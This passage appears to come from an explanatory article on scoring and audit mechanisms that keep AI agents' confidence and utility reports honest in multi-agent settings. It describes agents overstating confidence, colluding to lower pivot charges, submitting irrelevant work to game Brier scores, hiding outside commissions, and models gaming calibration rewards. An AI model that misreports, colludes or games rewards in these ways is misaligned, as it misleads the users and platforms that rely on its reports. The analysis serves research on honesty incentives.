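With exact calculations, compensated scoring did as well as audited pivot scoring. The two differed when the researchers added random errors to the payoffs that the program used:

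| Errors of size 0.05 | Compensated scoring | Audited pivot scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that changed the assignment of places | 18.6% | 11.2% |
| Quality of search results | 0.299 | 0.356 |

A designer could try to get the same protection from compensated scoring by giving the Brier score more weight. At 1.43 times the original weight, which made the typical range of payoffs equal under the two rules, 17.2% of reports still changed the assignment. The two rules gave comparable results only at about eight times the original weight. That increase also multiplies the score payments by eight and the variance that audits add to them by 64.

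The pivot charge is therefore useful when agents estimate their payoffs badly and mistakes near the cutoff have serious consequences. For agents that can read a payoff table, compensated scoring looks like the better starting point because it is simpler and the models reproduced the honest ranking more often under it.

### Paying with influence

Both rules need money or credits that the agents value. A group could instead reward its agents with influence, but giving it only to the agent with the best score can encourage dishonest reports. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) considers contests in which only the forecaster with the best score wins a prize. Suppose one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen,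 which it believes has a 20% chance. If it reports 95% instead, it wins if the event happens, which it believes has an 80% chance.

They prove that a rule for such a contest must use randomness to make honesty strictly best. They use a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning rises with the difference between its score and the others' average. The best forecaster is the most likely to win but can still lose.

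Weights based on past accuracy have a similar flaw. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that experts can gain influence by misreporting under a standard method of updating these weights. The method multiplies each expert's weight by a factor based on its error, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. Because the rescaling depends on the expert's own report, a proper score no longer guarantees honesty.

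Their alternative treats influence as a currency that experts bet. If an expert's loss is *ℓ* and the weighted average loss of the whole group is *L*, its weight *π* becomes

*π* · (1 − *η*(*ℓ* − *L*)),

where *η* is the share of its weight that it bets. Suppose three agents with equal weights report 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 for an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.49, with an average of 0.23. If *η* is 0.5, their new weights are 0.365, 0.345 and 0.290, which sum to 1 without rescaling. An agent's new weight falls in a straight line as its own squared error rises, so honesty maximizes the weight it can expect.

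This solution suits language models because it needs no money. But it assumes that an agent cares only about its influence in the next round. An agent whose user would profit from the current round's answer may still lie and accept a lower weight in the next.

### Where audited scoring breaks down

Rare audits make payments erratic. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the variance of payments with a 10% audit probability was 15 times as high as with full audits in the search task and 30 times as high in the database task. In more than half of the rounds, the platform audited none of the six agents. Winners still had to pay their pivot charges in those rounds, so an agent with a small balance could run out of credits before the platform audited it and paid it back. The proof of honesty assumes that agents care only about their average payoff.

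The platform must also know what a place is worth to each agent. When its estimate was off by 5%, exact matches in the optimizer's replay fell from 100% to 46.5% under audited pivot scoring and to about 15% under compensated scoring. A place was worth 1, so the error left a benefit or penalty of 0.05. Under compensated scoring, a leftover benefit of that size again makes overstatements of up to 0.22 profitable. Under audited pivot scoring, the limit is about 0.05 when a single place worth 1 is at stake. If the platform deducts too much, agents near the cutoff have a reason to understate their confidence instead.

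The platform can't cancel outside benefits that it doesn't know about. For example, a travel agent program might earn a secret commission when the group chooses a certain hotel. This is a serious gap for agents that serve different users, because their most important reasons to lie probably come from outside the platform.

Zhou and colleagues also leave collusion for future work. In the example with one place, agent 1 wins with a report of 0.70 and pays 0.60 if agent 2 is honest. If agent 2 lowers its report to 0.30, agent 1 pays only 0.30. Agent 2 loses 0.09 of its expected score, so the two can share a net gain of 0.21. Compensated scoring is safer against collusion because, once the platform has cancelled the benefit of winning, an agent's payoff depends only on its own report and outcome, so its partners cannot raise it.

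Another gap is that both rules take the agents' contributions as given. An agent that submits something obviously irrelevant and honestly reports 0 earns a perfect Brier score of 1. Agent 1, with a good contribution and a belief of 0.70, expects a score of 0.79 and a surplus of 0.10 from winning. That totals 0.89, so it would do better by submitting something irrelevant and reporting 0.

Paying an extra 1 for every relevant contribution, whether or not it wins a place, would solve this problem. Agent 1 would then expect 1.59 from its good contribution, and reporting honestly would still be its best strategy because the bonus doesn't depend on its report. Developers have used the same idea in training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a reward that combines accuracy with the Brier score to encourage models to be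 right and well calibrated. But it found that models can game the reward when the amount for a correct answer varies with stated confidence.

### Why audits can't check utilities

An audit of confidence compares an agent's report with a fact that doesn't depend on the agent's word, such as whether a document is relevant or whether the Sunday train runs. Reported utility can't be checked this way. If agent 2 says that itinerary B is worth 8 to its user and the family chooses B, nothing that happens on the trip will show whether the right number was 8 or 12. The family could ask the user afterwards, but the answer would be another report that lacks a unit, and the user might have the same reason to exaggerate.

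Compensated scoring has the same problem, because the platform has to know the agent's utility to cancel it. If the mayor asked the forecaster how large his kickback was, the forecaster would understate it, because a larger answer would mean a larger deduction.

Some rules reward honesty without checking outcomes. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies one such rule, peer prediction, to language models. Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict other agents' answers, since honest answers to the same question tend to contain information about each other. It can work for the train timetable, which every agent has some evidence about, but is much less promising for one relative's dislike of camping, which the other agents may know nothing about.

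A group can still audit whether an agent represents its user faithfully by asking randomly selected users to choose between gambles that are equally good according to their agents' reports. If the users answer honestly, this would expose agent 2 if it reported 10 for B instead of 8, but not if it multiplied all its numbers by 1.5.
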